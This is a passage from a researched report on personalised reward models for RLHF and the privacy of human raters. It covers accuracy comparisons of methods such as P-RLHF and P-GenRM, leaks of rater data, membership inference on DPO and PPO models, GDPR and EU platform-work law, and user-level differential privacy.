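Training a separate reward model for each user was a strong baseline. P-RLHF was the most accurate method on all three datasets, beating the separate models by up to 6%, because it could also learn from other users. The benefit of personalisation depended on how much people disagreed, and was largest for the opposed synthetic users. On the human data, nearly all the methods performed about equally well, including a single model for everybody. The five workers in that dataset agreed with the majority verdict 81% to 87% of the time, which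 left little to personalise.

New users need to supply a fair amount of data. The best method for them was Group Preference Optimization (GPO), which trains a small network to predict someone's preferences from examples of their choices. With 30 to 300 pairs from a new user, it performed almost as well as a separate model trained on that user's full data. Giving the new user the reward model of the most similar existing user helped only slightly. Three hundred pairs is a lot to ask, since no PRISM participant in Raj's data gave more than 144 ratings.

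Personalisation also had side effects. Dong and colleagues took a reward model that already performed well on safety and reasoning and trained it further on individual users' preferences. On the synthetic datasets, its scores on safety and reasoning tests dropped by up to 20%, which they call a "personalization tax". They compared it with the model before the extra training, so some of the loss may come from further training on any narrow data, not from personalisation itself. On the human data, where there was little to personalise, the scores barely moved.

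Personalising helps most when a shared model serves a user badly. One of the eight synthetic users agreed with the majority on only a third of pairs. The shared model did badly for this user, a separate model did well, and P-RLHF fell in between. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, found the same pattern on this dataset. An ordinary reward model predicted 87.9% of the choices of users with common tastes and 56.7% of those with rare ones. P-RLHF raised these figures to 89.3% and 70.3%. Even with a vector for every user, most of the training signal comes from the majority.

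PAFO reduces the gap by training a specialist model for each taste group, then training a single model to reproduce the specialists' judgements. This raised accuracy to 91.1% for common tastes and 75.0% for rare ones. PAFO requires a user identifier, samples of the user's past choices and, during training, the user's taste group, so improving accuracy for users with rare tastes means recording more about them.

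### Better results on real people in 2026

Evidence from real users with varied tastes was discouraging until recently. In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on data from PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two chatbots' answers. An earlier team had filtered both datasets to keep difficult cases where personalisation might help. The table gives the percentage of choices that 8-billion-parameter models predicted correctly. Variational Preference Learning (VPL) condenses a user's past choices into a hidden variable.

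| Method | PRISM | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 63.3 | 67.2 |
| GPO | 57.3 | 57.9 |
| VPL | 58.3 | 58.1 |
| P-GenRM | 65.3 | 72.7 |
| P-GenRM, extra computation | 68.1 | 75.9 |

The two older personalised methods did clearly worse than a model that ignored the user. P-GenRM, from Alibaba, did better. It uses a sample of the user's past choices to write a short description of the person, derives weighted criteria for the question at hand, and scores each response against them. The criteria for the same user can therefore change with the situation, for example favouring brevity while driving and more expressive answers in casual conversation. The version with extra computation repeats this 16 times and averages the scores, together with scores based on the preferences of 8 similar users.

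On PRISM, the best personalised model beat the ordinary one by about 5 percentage points. Some of that gain may not come from information about the user, since P-GenRM writes out its reasoning and makes many attempts, while the ordinary model gives its score at once. P-GenRM also predicted PRISM scores better than PEBS did when Raj tested both on conversations not used in the fit, reducing the error by 8.13% compared with 5.88% for PEBS.

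In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), Ma, Gao and colleagues tested leading reward models on pairs of responses of equal general quality, only one of which suits the particular user. The models struggled, and the best scored 75.9%, according to Raj.

P-GenRM's profile is also the most revealing described so far, because it is a written description of a person's values and habits that anyone can read. A reliability score is a single number, and a P-RLHF vector can't be interpreted without the model that uses it.

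### Can group traits replace identifiers?

If people of the same age, sex or education had the same tastes, a developer could personalise by group and delete the rater identifiers. Two studies seem to disagree about whether this would work. Both use the same dataset, in which more than 17,000 people in the United States rated how toxic online comments were and answered questions about themselves.

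In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) trained a language model to predict a person's rating of a comment, from 0 to 4, using the comment and a written description of the rater. With the comment alone, the average error was 0.88. Adding either demographic facts or the rater's answers to a short survey reduced it to 0.79. The survey asked which kinds of websites they used, whether they had been a target of toxic content and whether they thought such content was a problem. Adding both reduced the error to 0.69, 22% lower than with the comment alone.

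Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, found no such benefit. The title refers to the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. Their model learned a small set of parameters for each of 5,002 raters, from about 22 ratings per person. They then added parameters shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation, and compared the results with those from randomly assigned groups. For women, the model scored 62.2 out of 100 without groups, 62.3 with real gender groups and 62.4 with random ones. The differences were not statistically significant for any trait.

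The results are compatible because the studies asked different questions. Fleisig and colleagues compared knowing a person's traits with knowing nothing about them, while Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether knowing the traits helps when the person's own ratings are already known. Traits can help when a developer has nothing else, but they add little once the developer has even twenty or so of the person's own ratings. Orlikowski and colleagues tested one trait at a time, so combinations might do better.

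When Fleisig and colleagues added identifiers, the error rose to 0.92. They suspect that their language model makes poor use of arbitrary codes and is better suited to descriptions in words, so the result isn't good evidence that traits are more informative than a person's own record.

In work on chatbots, individual records have also been more useful than demographic facts. Zhang and colleagues asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to predict PRISM participants' choices without any special training. It was right 52.0% of the time with no information about the person, 53.0% with demographic facts and 56.2% with examples of the person's past choices. Raj checked whether age, gender, region, education, politics or fluency in English could explain the slopes and offsets in PEBS. Only gender had a statistically reliable effect, and it accounted for 1.8% of the variation in offsets.

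Groups based on taste are little better as a substitute. When P-GenRM scored PRISM responses using only the preferences of eight similar users, its accuracy fell from 65.3% to 57.7%. Finding similar users also requires a record of the person's own tastes.

A more promising substitute is to ask people what they want. PRISM participants wrote instructions for their ideal chatbot, such as to be kind and stick to the facts. In a small test with OpenAI's o3 model, Zhang and colleagues found that these instructions raised accuracy from 62.4% to 64.2%, while demographic facts raised it to 63.3%. Users can read, change or withdraw their instructions, and the developer doesn't need a history of their votes.

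Group traits are themselves personal data, and often more sensitive than a list of preferred answers. The toxicity dataset records raters' politics, their sexual orientation and how important religion is to them. Fleisig and colleagues recommend the survey questions partly because they are less intrusive, and using the survey alone was as accurate as using demographics alone. But the most accurate version used both, and the combined answers came close to identifying people. Fewer than 9% of the distinct sets of answers belonged to more than one rater, so a developer who deleted the identifiers but kept the answers could still group most people's ratings by person.

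## What records of individual raters can expose

Records that link ratings to a person become more dangerous once people outside the developer obtain them. Information about raters can leak from four places: the files of the company that pays them, a dataset that researchers publish, a learned profile such as a P-RLHF vector, and the finished model. The evidence of harm is strongest for company files and weakest for finished models.

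### Company files

Developers often hire raters through outside companies, which need to know whom to pay and whose work to trust. The data-labelling company Scale AI kept such records in public Google Docs, which came to light in 2025. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, the documents exposed sensitive information about thousands of contractors. Spreadsheets listed personal Gmail addresses next to labels such as "high quality", "low quality" and "cheating", and one file was titled "Good and Bad Folks".

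These labels are a crude version of RE-PO's reliability score. They contain none of a worker's opinions, but the word "cheating" next to an email address is an accusation that a future employer could read. The accusation may also be wrong, as can RGPO's low scores for raters with a single vote.

Scale AI's files were open to anyone, but the contractor Mercor lost data to an attack. Mercor recruits people to give feedback on AI models, and its clients have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), sent to its experts in June, traces the breach to LiteLLM, a widely used software tool into which an intruder had inserted malware. The notice confirms that the incident affected personal information and offers credit monitoring. Fortune (2026) reported that the hacking group Lapsus$ posted samples of what it claimed was the stolen data. The samples appeared to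 include Slack data, internal tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Bindley (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal that workers had filed at least seven class-action lawsuits by late April, and that the allegedly exposed material included interviews, facial biometrics and screenshots.

A developer doesn't need a video of someone's face to weight that person's labels. The same breach could have happened at Mercor even if it had scored nobody, so methods that avoid profiles would remove only part of the risk. As another precaution, the contractor could keep the names and send the developer only random codes. A thief would then need files from both companies to connect a name with a taste profile.

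### Codes in published datasets

Researchers who publish labels usually replace names with codes, but some codes are easy to trace. Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, gives each worker a permanent code and shares it with whoever posted the task. Shmueli, Fell and colleagues (2021) explain in *Beyond Fair Pay* that Amazon used the same code for the worker's account on its other sites. A web search for the code could therefore lead to the worker's Amazon product reviews, and from there to the worker's identity. Matthew Lease and co-authors described the problem in 2013, but a 2015 paper on crowdsourced translation still printed workers' codes in a figure that ranked the workers.

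Many datasets could have had this flaw. Shmueli and colleagues found 703 papers that used crowdworkers at three leading language-processing conferences between 2015 and 2020, and 80% of the tasks ran on Mechanical Turk. Only 14 of the papers mentioned an ethics board.

Shmueli and colleagues recommend storing a substitute code that nobody can map back to the original. A random number is safer for this than the output of a standard hash function, which always turns the same input into the same output. Anyone else who has hired the same worker can run the function on the codes in their own files and look for matches.

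Even a random code links all of a worker's labels, and the labels may be revealing. Shmueli and colleagues rate the risk of exposing sensitive information as low when workers label facts, medium when they give subjective labels or evaluate text, and high when they write text themselves. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but they suggest that PRISM carries more risk than a dataset of preference labels alone, because its participants wrote their own messages to the chatbots. A single message that mentions an employer and a home town might identify its author.

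### Learned profiles

A table of rater vectors with no names, labels or text could still expose people if their tastes predict something more private. *RAID* (2025), a paper on defending recommender systems, describes how attackers exploit this. They collect ratings from people who have disclosed their gender, for example, and train a classifier to predict it from the ratings. They then apply the classifier to people who have disclosed nothing. Logistic regression on film ratings is enough to predict gender. PRISM links chatbot ratings to survey answers, so it could supply the training examples for a similar attack on chatbot raters.

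In *You Are What You Annotate*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) looked for a link between learned vectors and raters' demographic traits. In one of their datasets, 1,481 raters aged 50 and over judged how positive or negative texts were on a five-point scale. The researchers learned a vector for each rater from their labels, sorted the vectors into five clusters and compared the clusters with the raters' survey answers. The most common traits in one cluster were male, aged 70 to 79, somewhat conservative and with a household income of at least $150,000. In another, they were female, aged 90 to 99, very liberal and with a household income below $10,000.

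These portraits are weaker evidence than they seem. In three of the five clusters, the most prevalent age is 90 or above, which can hardly be true of most of the raters. The likely cause is a correction for unequal group sizes, which in effect ranks each trait by the share of its holders who are in the cluster. If a dataset has only one rater over 100, that rater's cluster contains 100% of the age bracket, so "over 100" ranks above any common bracket spread across several clusters. A single rater can therefore determine the age shown for the whole cluster.

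Each "taste" vector is an average of learned vectors for the five possible labels, so it depends only on how often the rater used each label. It therefore describes how the rater uses the scale, which is less than the word "taste" suggests. In this it is much like an offset in PEBS, and traits hardly predicted those offsets.

The film ratings show that leaving a trait out of the inputs doesn't keep it out of the vector. This weakens Deng and colleagues' argument that their method protects privacy because it doesn't rely on demographic features. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) are more cautious about *EpiPersona*, their method for learning a profile of each user's stable preferences. They warn that such profiles may encode political beliefs, health conditions or socioeconomic status, although they didn't measure whether theirs do.

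A thief who stole both a rater's taste profile and the reward model could misuse the profile without any demographic data. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) represent each user by weights on shared reward functions, much as Barreto and colleagues do. With the weights and the functions, the thief could score two answers about immigration, for example, and see which one the person would probably prefer.

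For now, many of these guesses would be wrong. The best version of *EpiPersona* as a reward model correctly predicted 60.2% of new PRISM users' choices, compared with 50% for random guessing. But if profiles become more accurate for the developer, they will also become more accurate for anyone who steals them.

### The finished model

Far more people can use a finished model than can access the developer's files. The main test of whether a model reveals its training data is membership inference, in which an attacker who already has a record tries to find out whether the developer trained the model on it.

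Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2025) applied this to preference data in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, which first appeared in 2024. Their test compares the trained model, π, with the model before preference training, π₀:

score = π(chosen)/π₀(chosen) − π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)

If training has made the preferred answer 1.5 times as likely and the rejected answer 0.6 times as likely, the score is 0.9. A high score suggests that the pair was in the training data.

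They compared DPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for training a language model against a separate reward model. The table shows the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen training pair scores higher than a randomly chosen pair from outside the training data. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. The Stack Exchange pairs are answers to programming questions, and the IMDB pairs are film reviews in which the more positive text counts as preferred.

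| Model | Stack Exchange, DPO | Stack Exchange, PPO | IMDB, DPO | IMDB, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

DPO trains directly on the preference labels, while PPO uses only the reward model's scores, which probably explains most of the difference. The film reviews were safer because the task is easy. Mistral learned to tell positive from negative reviews within a fifth of one pass through the data, so it treated new pairs much like the ones it had seen.

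Even with an AUROC of 0.93, most of the pairs an attacker flags can be false alarms. A test with that AUROC could catch 79% of the training pairs and wrongly flag 10% of the others. If an attacker has 10,000 candidate pairs and only 100 were in the training data, that test will correctly flag about 79 pairs and wrongly flag about 990. The attacker also needs the trained model's output probabilities and either the starting model or a closely related one, which is realistic for open models but much less so for a chatbot that returns only text.

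The test shows whether the developer used a record, but not who supplied it. It couldn't have identified a rater in these experiments, because the preferences came from vote totals on Stack Exchange and from the sentiment of the IMDB texts. To connect a record with a person, an attacker needs other information. If the attacker knows that a particular user wrote the prompt and that users vote on answers to their own prompts, a successful test would suggest that that user voted. Running the test with the two answers in both orders would suggest which one the user chose.

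An attacker could also combine many records from one person. If PPO's 0.52 reflects a real signal and each record adds independent evidence, 400 records would raise the AUROC to about 0.84. The attacker would already need to have those records and would learn only that the person took part. Even so, a guarantee that protects one record at a time may not protect someone who has contributed hundreds.

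Feng and colleagues' results for PPO also don't show that a reward model is safe to publish, because they tested the final language model. The reward model is fitted directly to the labels, as a DPO model is, and might leak about as much. No one appears to have published a demonstration of identifying a particular rater from a reward model. This could mean that it is difficult, or that nobody has seriously tried.

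More recent studies examine reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers and there are no raters. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) finds that the risk depends more on how the model behaves on a prompt than on how closely it fits a stored answer. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) finds that when a model was trained this way on maths problems, it was much harder to detect whether an example was in the training data than when the model was trained on worked solutions, apparently because the reward never used those solutions. This result is consistent with the gap between DPO and PPO, but it adds no evidence about raters.

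### How privacy worries create noise

Raters who worry about exposure can lie to protect themselves. Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023) surveyed Mechanical Turk workers for *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*. After dropping 59 of the 207 responses as spam or incomplete, they found that 79.6% of the remaining workers said they would answer a question untruthfully if it felt like a violation of privacy. Questions about age cause 52.0% to answer untruthfully, by their own account, compared with 41.5% for gender and 32.2% for education.

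The survey doesn't show what share of the answers in any dataset is false, but even a modest share would matter to a developer who personalises by group. If two equally large age groups differ by 10 points in their average harm scores, and 20% of each group claim to belong to the other, the measured difference will be only 6 points. False answers could be why some earlier studies found weak links between traits and ratings, at least where the raters were anonymous crowdworkers.

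Being traceable seems to worry workers less than being asked personal questions. About half (51.3%) said they knew worker codes existed but hadn't changed their behaviour. They may not have known what someone could find by searching for their code.

A rater who suspects that disagreement lowers a hidden score, or that votes on political answers stay on file, has an incentive to pick the response the majority seems likely to prefer. RE-PO would then raise its estimate of that rater's reliability. Huang, Fleisig and Klein didn't ask whether workers misreport which of two AI responses they prefer.

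## How European and Californian law treats scores of raters

European privacy law, mainly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people some rights over hidden scores about them but doesn't ban such scores. The GDPR applies to companies established in the EU, wherever their raters live, and to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. No court or regulator appears to have applied it to the scores that RLHF methods produce, so how it applies to raters is a matter of interpretation.

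### Reliability and taste as profiling

Article 4(4) of the GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate "certain personal aspects" of someone, such as performance at work, reliability or personal preferences. *Top 10 operational impacts of the GDPR*, a guide from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), splits this definition into two conditions: the processing must be automated, and it must use personal data to evaluate something about a person.

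RE-PO's reliability score seems to meet both parts of the definition, since software calculates it and it evaluates a particular person. A P-RLHF vector also fits because its purpose is to predict one person's preferences, and the definition covers such predictions even though nobody can read the vector. The PEBS offset may also fit, since how strictly someone scores is plausibly an aspect of their behaviour. The definition's list includes nothing quite like the offset, but it only gives examples.

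Some records about raters probably fall outside the GDPR's definition of profiling. Thomas Helbing's *Profiling (Article 4(4) GDPR)*, a lawyer's commentary, treats evaluation as the core criterion, so the processing has to aim at statements about a person. A count of how often raters contradict themselves on one question describes the question rather than any rater. RGPO's final weights describe pairs of responses, but RGPO has to profile the raters to calculate them. Deleting the confusion matrices afterwards shortens the profiling, but the profiling still takes place.

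Profiling is lawful if the company has a legal basis for it, such as a legitimate interest that the person's interests don't override. The person can ask for a copy of their data. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an examiner's comments on a written exam were the candidate's personal data. A reliability score is a similar kind of comment, so a rater would probably have a right to see theirs.

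### A code in place of a name

These rules apply only to personal data, meaning information that relates to an identifiable person. If a company replaces its raters' names with random codes but keeps the list that connects the two, it can still identify every rater. The GDPR calls this pseudonymisation, and the labels remain personal data in that company's hands. The same is true of votes that a chatbot company stores under a code if it can look up the user's account.

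The data are harder to classify once they reach someone who doesn't have the list. The Court of Justice considered this in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that handles failing banks, had to decide whether to compensate the former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español, according to the Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). The SRB collected their comments, replaced the names with random codes and passed some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte. Only the SRB could link the codes back to names, as datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement* explains. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, objected that the SRB hadn't told people about Deloitte.

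The court held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who expressed it. Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025) reports that coded data, according to the court, aren't always personal data for a recipient. But the court also held that the duty to inform people applies when an organisation collects their data, so what the SRB had to tell them didn't depend on whether Deloitte could identify anyone. The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* points out that this regulation defines personal data and pseudonymisation exactly as the GDPR does.

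A preference label is an opinion about two responses, so by this reasoning it relates to the rater. If a contractor sends a developer 50,000 labels under random codes and keeps the names, the labels are personal data for the contractor, which should tell raters at the outset that the developer will receive them. Whether they are also personal data for the developer depends on whether it could realistically find out who the raters are. The developer has a good case that they are not if it receives only choices between responses. Its case is weaker if the raters also wrote the prompts, as in PRISM, or if its contract lets it demand the names. Even if the labels are not personal data for the developer, any scores it returns by code are personal data for the contractor, which can match each score to a worker.

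The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to write a recipient-based test into the GDPR, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Data would no longer be personal for a company that couldn't reasonably identify the person, even if another company could. According to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, the Commission said it was taking account of the court's rulings. The EDPS and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, argued that the change didn't match the case law and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data (EDPB and EDPS, 2026).

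The proposal has since lost support. A draft circulated among member states in February 2026 and a compromise text of 21 May both dropped the new definition, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). Marina Kaljurand, who is drafting the European Parliament's position, also opposes changing the definition, Tar reported on 1 July in *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker* (2026). Governments still hadn't agreed on the package at that point. The new definition would mainly have helped developers who receive coded labels and can't get the raters' names, with little benefit to contractors and chatbot companies that hold names or accounts.

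### Lowering a weight and cutting off a worker

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone if those decisions have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. A company may still make such decisions if a contract with the person requires it, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can give their own view, contest the outcome and demand that a human step in.

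If RE-PO lowers a rater's reliability from 0.9 to 0.6, the rater's labels have much less effect on the model. Article 22 probably doesn't apply, even if no human reviewed the change, as long as the rater's pay and tasks stay the same. The rater does lose influence over a system that millions of people may use, but a single rater's influence is tiny and nobody has a legal right to it. The loss of influence is a stronger objection when a method discounts everyone who shares a minority taste, but that harm falls on a group, and Article 22 protects individuals against decisions about them.

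If the contractor's software stops offering tasks to anyone below 0.65, a rater with the same score of 0.6 loses an income, and Article 22 very probably applies. The closest precedent is the €824,990,000 fine that the Dutch data protection authority imposed on Uber in 2026. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud or when customer reviews were too low, and deactivated them permanently if the reviews stayed low. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered incidents between 2018 and 2022. The authority also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about the automated decisions. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, calls the fine the second-largest penalty under European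 privacy law. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed, so there is no final ruling yet.

Like a low customer rating, a low reliability score partly measures whether other people shared the worker's idea of a good job. Uber both held the ratings and blocked the drivers, but in RLHF the developer may calculate the score and the contractor may act on it.

The Court of Justice dealt with a similar division of labour in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay a loan. After a woman's bank refused her a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied the number and the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. Otherwise, the agency could withhold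 the explanation because it hadn't decided anything, and the bank couldn't give one because it didn't know the method.

By analogy, a developer that sends reliability scores to a contractor could be making automated decisions about the raters, even if it has never dismissed anyone and doesn't know their names. This would still be true if a manager at the contractor approved every removal without looking further, because the score would determine the outcome. If the developer uses the scores only as weights, the same calculation probably falls outside Article 22. A developer that wants to stay outside Article 22 should therefore not share the scores with whoever hires and pays the raters. The GDPR's principle of purpose limitation is another reason not to share them, since it restricts companies from using data for a purpose incompatible with the one they were collected for.

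### The Platform Work Directive

Paid raters in the EU may get stronger protection from the Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024). It regulates the software that manages workers, and those rules protect the self-employed as well as employees.

Under the European Union's directive, a company is a "digital labour platform" if it provides a service at least partly online and at a client's request, organises people's paid work as an essential part of that service, and uses automated systems to monitor the workers or make decisions about them. The preamble mentions platforms for "microwork", small online tasks "such as tagging". Choosing the better of two responses for a fee is close to tagging, so the directive very probably covers platforms that give such tasks to people in the EU. It doesn't cover users who vote for free, or raters who work in Kenya or the Philippines.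 A developer that buys labels is normally the client, and most of the duties fall on the platform.

The directive applies at an earlier stage than Article 22. It defines an automated monitoring system as any system that supports "monitoring, supervising or evaluating" work performance electronically, whether or not a decision follows. A platform's system for calculating reliability scores could therefore qualify even if the scores serve only as training weights. The platform might argue that it is evaluating labels, not workers. That defence is stronger for a method that weights each label without rater identifiers than for RE-PO.

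Platforms must tell workers in writing, by the first working day, which automated systems they use and what those systems monitor. If a system helps to make significant decisions, the platform must also tell workers its main parameters and how much each one counts. A platform that assigned work by RE-PO score would have to explain what lowers the score. That would be fairer to the raters but would give them more reason to guess the expected answer.

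Platforms must also assess the effects on data protection and ask workers for their views. Under the preamble, platforms can't rely on workers' consent to process their data, because people who depend on a platform for work often can't refuse.

Some profiles may be illegal however the platform uses them. Platforms must not use automated systems to process data on a worker's emotional or psychological state, or to infer political opinions, religious beliefs or health. A written description of a worker's values, like those P-GenRM produces for users, could easily include an inference about politics, though a vector that only correlates with politics is less clearly one. The ban may also cover a score for attentiveness. Attention is a psychological state in the ordinary sense, but the drafters may have had stress or mood in mind.

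A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Under the preamble, restriction includes limiting access to assignments, so software that automatically sent fewer tasks to low-scoring raters would probably break the rule. Lower pay isn't listed, although a large enough cut might count as an "equivalent detriment". In any case, workers can demand an explanation of decisions that a system made or supported. If the platform refuses to pay for work, it must give written reasons and answer a request for review within two weeks. Workers can also take their ratings to another platform, which helps raters with good records but creates another copy of the data.

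Breaches of these rules carry the same maximum fines as serious breaches of the GDPR, €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But only four member states put the rules into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline*. They were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, according to Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, hadn't published a draft by 1 December, according to Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. A rater in Germany generally can't enforce the directive against a private platform until Germany puts it into national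 law, but can already use the GDPR.

### California

The California Privacy Protection Agency adopted rules on automated decisions in 2025, and businesses that already use such systems must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules apply to larger businesses and certain others that handle a lot of personal data, and protect California residents, including employees and independent contractors.

California's rules on automated decisions cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in a "significant decision", such as one about hiring, pay, suspension or termination. Automatically removing a rater who scores below a cutoff is very probably such a decision, though lowering a label's weight isn't. The business would have to give the rater notice beforehand and explain on request how the system reached its result. Workers can also opt out in some cases, but not if the business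 offers a proper appeal to a human. A business can avoid these duties by having a person make the decision, if that person understands the score, considers other relevant information and has the authority to overrule the score.

A separate duty could apply to the score itself. Businesses must carry out a risk assessment before they use automated processing to infer certain traits of workers from systematic observation. These traits include performance at work, reliability and personal preferences, as in the GDPR's definition of profiling. Recording every label a rater gives over several months looks like systematic observation, although the agency's examples are mostly technologies such as video recording and location tracking. Businesses have until the end of 2027 to complete the assessment for profiling that began before 2026 and continues.

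## Hiding each rater's contribution: user-level differential privacy

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues defined in 2006, adds enough randomness to training that the same model would have been almost as likely if one rater's contribution had been different. This limits what anyone can learn about that rater from the trained model, whereas privacy law limits what a company may do with the rater's record.

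### One label or one person

Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in a single contribution, and a training procedure M that involves some randomness. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible results,

P(M(D) falls in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) falls in S) + δ

The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger privacy. The number δ is a small allowance for the privacy guarantee to fail, often 1 in 100,000.

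Suppose an attacker thinks a rater is equally likely to have voted for A or B, and then studies the model. Leaving δ aside, the attacker's confidence in either answer can rise to at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε), which is 73% when ε is 1, 95% when it is 3 and 99.97% when it is 8. A real attacker may learn far less than these worst cases allow, but an ε of 8 guarantees very little privacy.

The definition does not specify what counts as one contribution. *Mean Estimation with User-level Privacy under Data Heterogeneity* (Cummings, Feldman and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes event-level privacy, which protects one data point, from user-level privacy, which protects everything a person supplied. The difference is large for a rater who supplies many labels. If a method protects each label with a budget of 0.5, its guarantee for someone with 50 labels weakens to a budget of 50 × 0.5 = 25, and e^25 is about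 72 billion.

### Flipping labels at random

Randomised response is the simplest private method. Stanley Warner proposed it in 1965 for surveys on sensitive subjects. Software flips each label with a known probability before anyone uses it, so a rater can deny having made the recorded choice. With a privacy budget of ε, the software keeps the true label with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

With a budget of 3 and one label per rater, that probability is 0.95, and the developer loses little. But if a rater supplies 100 labels, a user-level guarantee has to cover all of them together, so each label gets a budget of 0.03. The software then keeps each label with probability 0.5075, barely better than a coin toss.

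On an evenly split question, a label kept with probability p carries (2p − 1)² times as much information as an unflipped one. The table applies this to a rater with a total budget of 3.

| Labels from the rater | Chance of keeping each | Combined worth, in unflipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.953 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.574 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.5075 | 0.02 |

The more labels a rater supplies, the less information those labels provide in total. If a rater supplies 100 labels, the developer would do better to pick one at random, use the whole privacy budget on it and discard the other 99.

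*Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan, 2023) studies this method for reward models, using a loss corrected for the known flip rate. It distinguishes local from central privacy. Under local privacy, the flip happens before the label reaches the developer, who never learns the true choice. Under central privacy, the developer collects the true labels and adds randomness later. Local privacy protects raters from the developer too, but it reduces accuracy more. With n labels, the extra error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n under local privacy and 1/n under central privacy, so a hundred times as many labels would cut it tenfold under local privacy and a hundredfold under central privacy.

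Randomised response can still work well when the guarantee covers single labels. *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (2026) trained models on answers to the World Values Survey and found that simple methods applied to the labels did better than adding noise during training.

### AUP-RLHF

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, designed a central method, AUP-RLHF, that protects all of a rater's labels at once. It trains a reward model by adjusting weights on fixed features of the responses. Each training step works with gradients, which are lists of numbers that give the direction and size of the change a label calls for:

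1. Draw a random batch of raters and average the gradients of each rater's labels, so that every rater contributes one gradient.
2. Count how many of the batch lie within a distance τ of each rater. If the average count is below roughly 80% of the batch, stop training.
3. Count again within 2τ. Drop raters who have fewer than half of the batch nearby, and keep those who have at least two thirds. Keep the ones in between with a probability that rises from 0 to 1.
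4. Average the remaining gradients, add random noise in proportion to τ, and update the reward model.

An older method, user-wise DP-SGD, shortens any rater's gradient that exceeds a fixed length and scales the noise to that length. AUP-RLHF can use less noise because an average over many labels varies less than a single label. If all raters have the same tastes, their averages differ only by chance, by an amount proportional to 1/√m, where m is the number of labels per rater. With 100 labels each, τ can be a tenth of its value with one label each.

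The table compares the theoretical limits on the error in the reward model's weights, ignoring constants and logarithms. The example has d = 100 features, n = 10,000 raters, m = 50 labels per rater and a privacy budget of 3.

| Bound | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised response | d√m / (ε√n) | 2.36 |
| AUP-RLHF, from the paper's introduction | d√d / (εn√m) | 0.005 |
| AUP-RLHF, from the full theorem | d/√(mn) + d√d / (εn√m) | 0.146 |
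| Minimum for any user-level private method | d/√(mn) + √d / (εn√m) | 0.141 |

The introduction's figure for AUP-RLHF can't be the whole error. Once there are more than d/ε² raters, which is only 11 in the example, it falls below the minimum that the same paper proves for every private method. The full theorem resolves the contradiction. It includes the ordinary sampling error, d/√(mn), which the introduction leaves out. With that term restored, AUP-RLHF is close to the minimum in the example, although its privacy term is still d times larger than the one in the lower bound. (The formulas assume that the features vary about equally in every direction, which is the most favourable case.)

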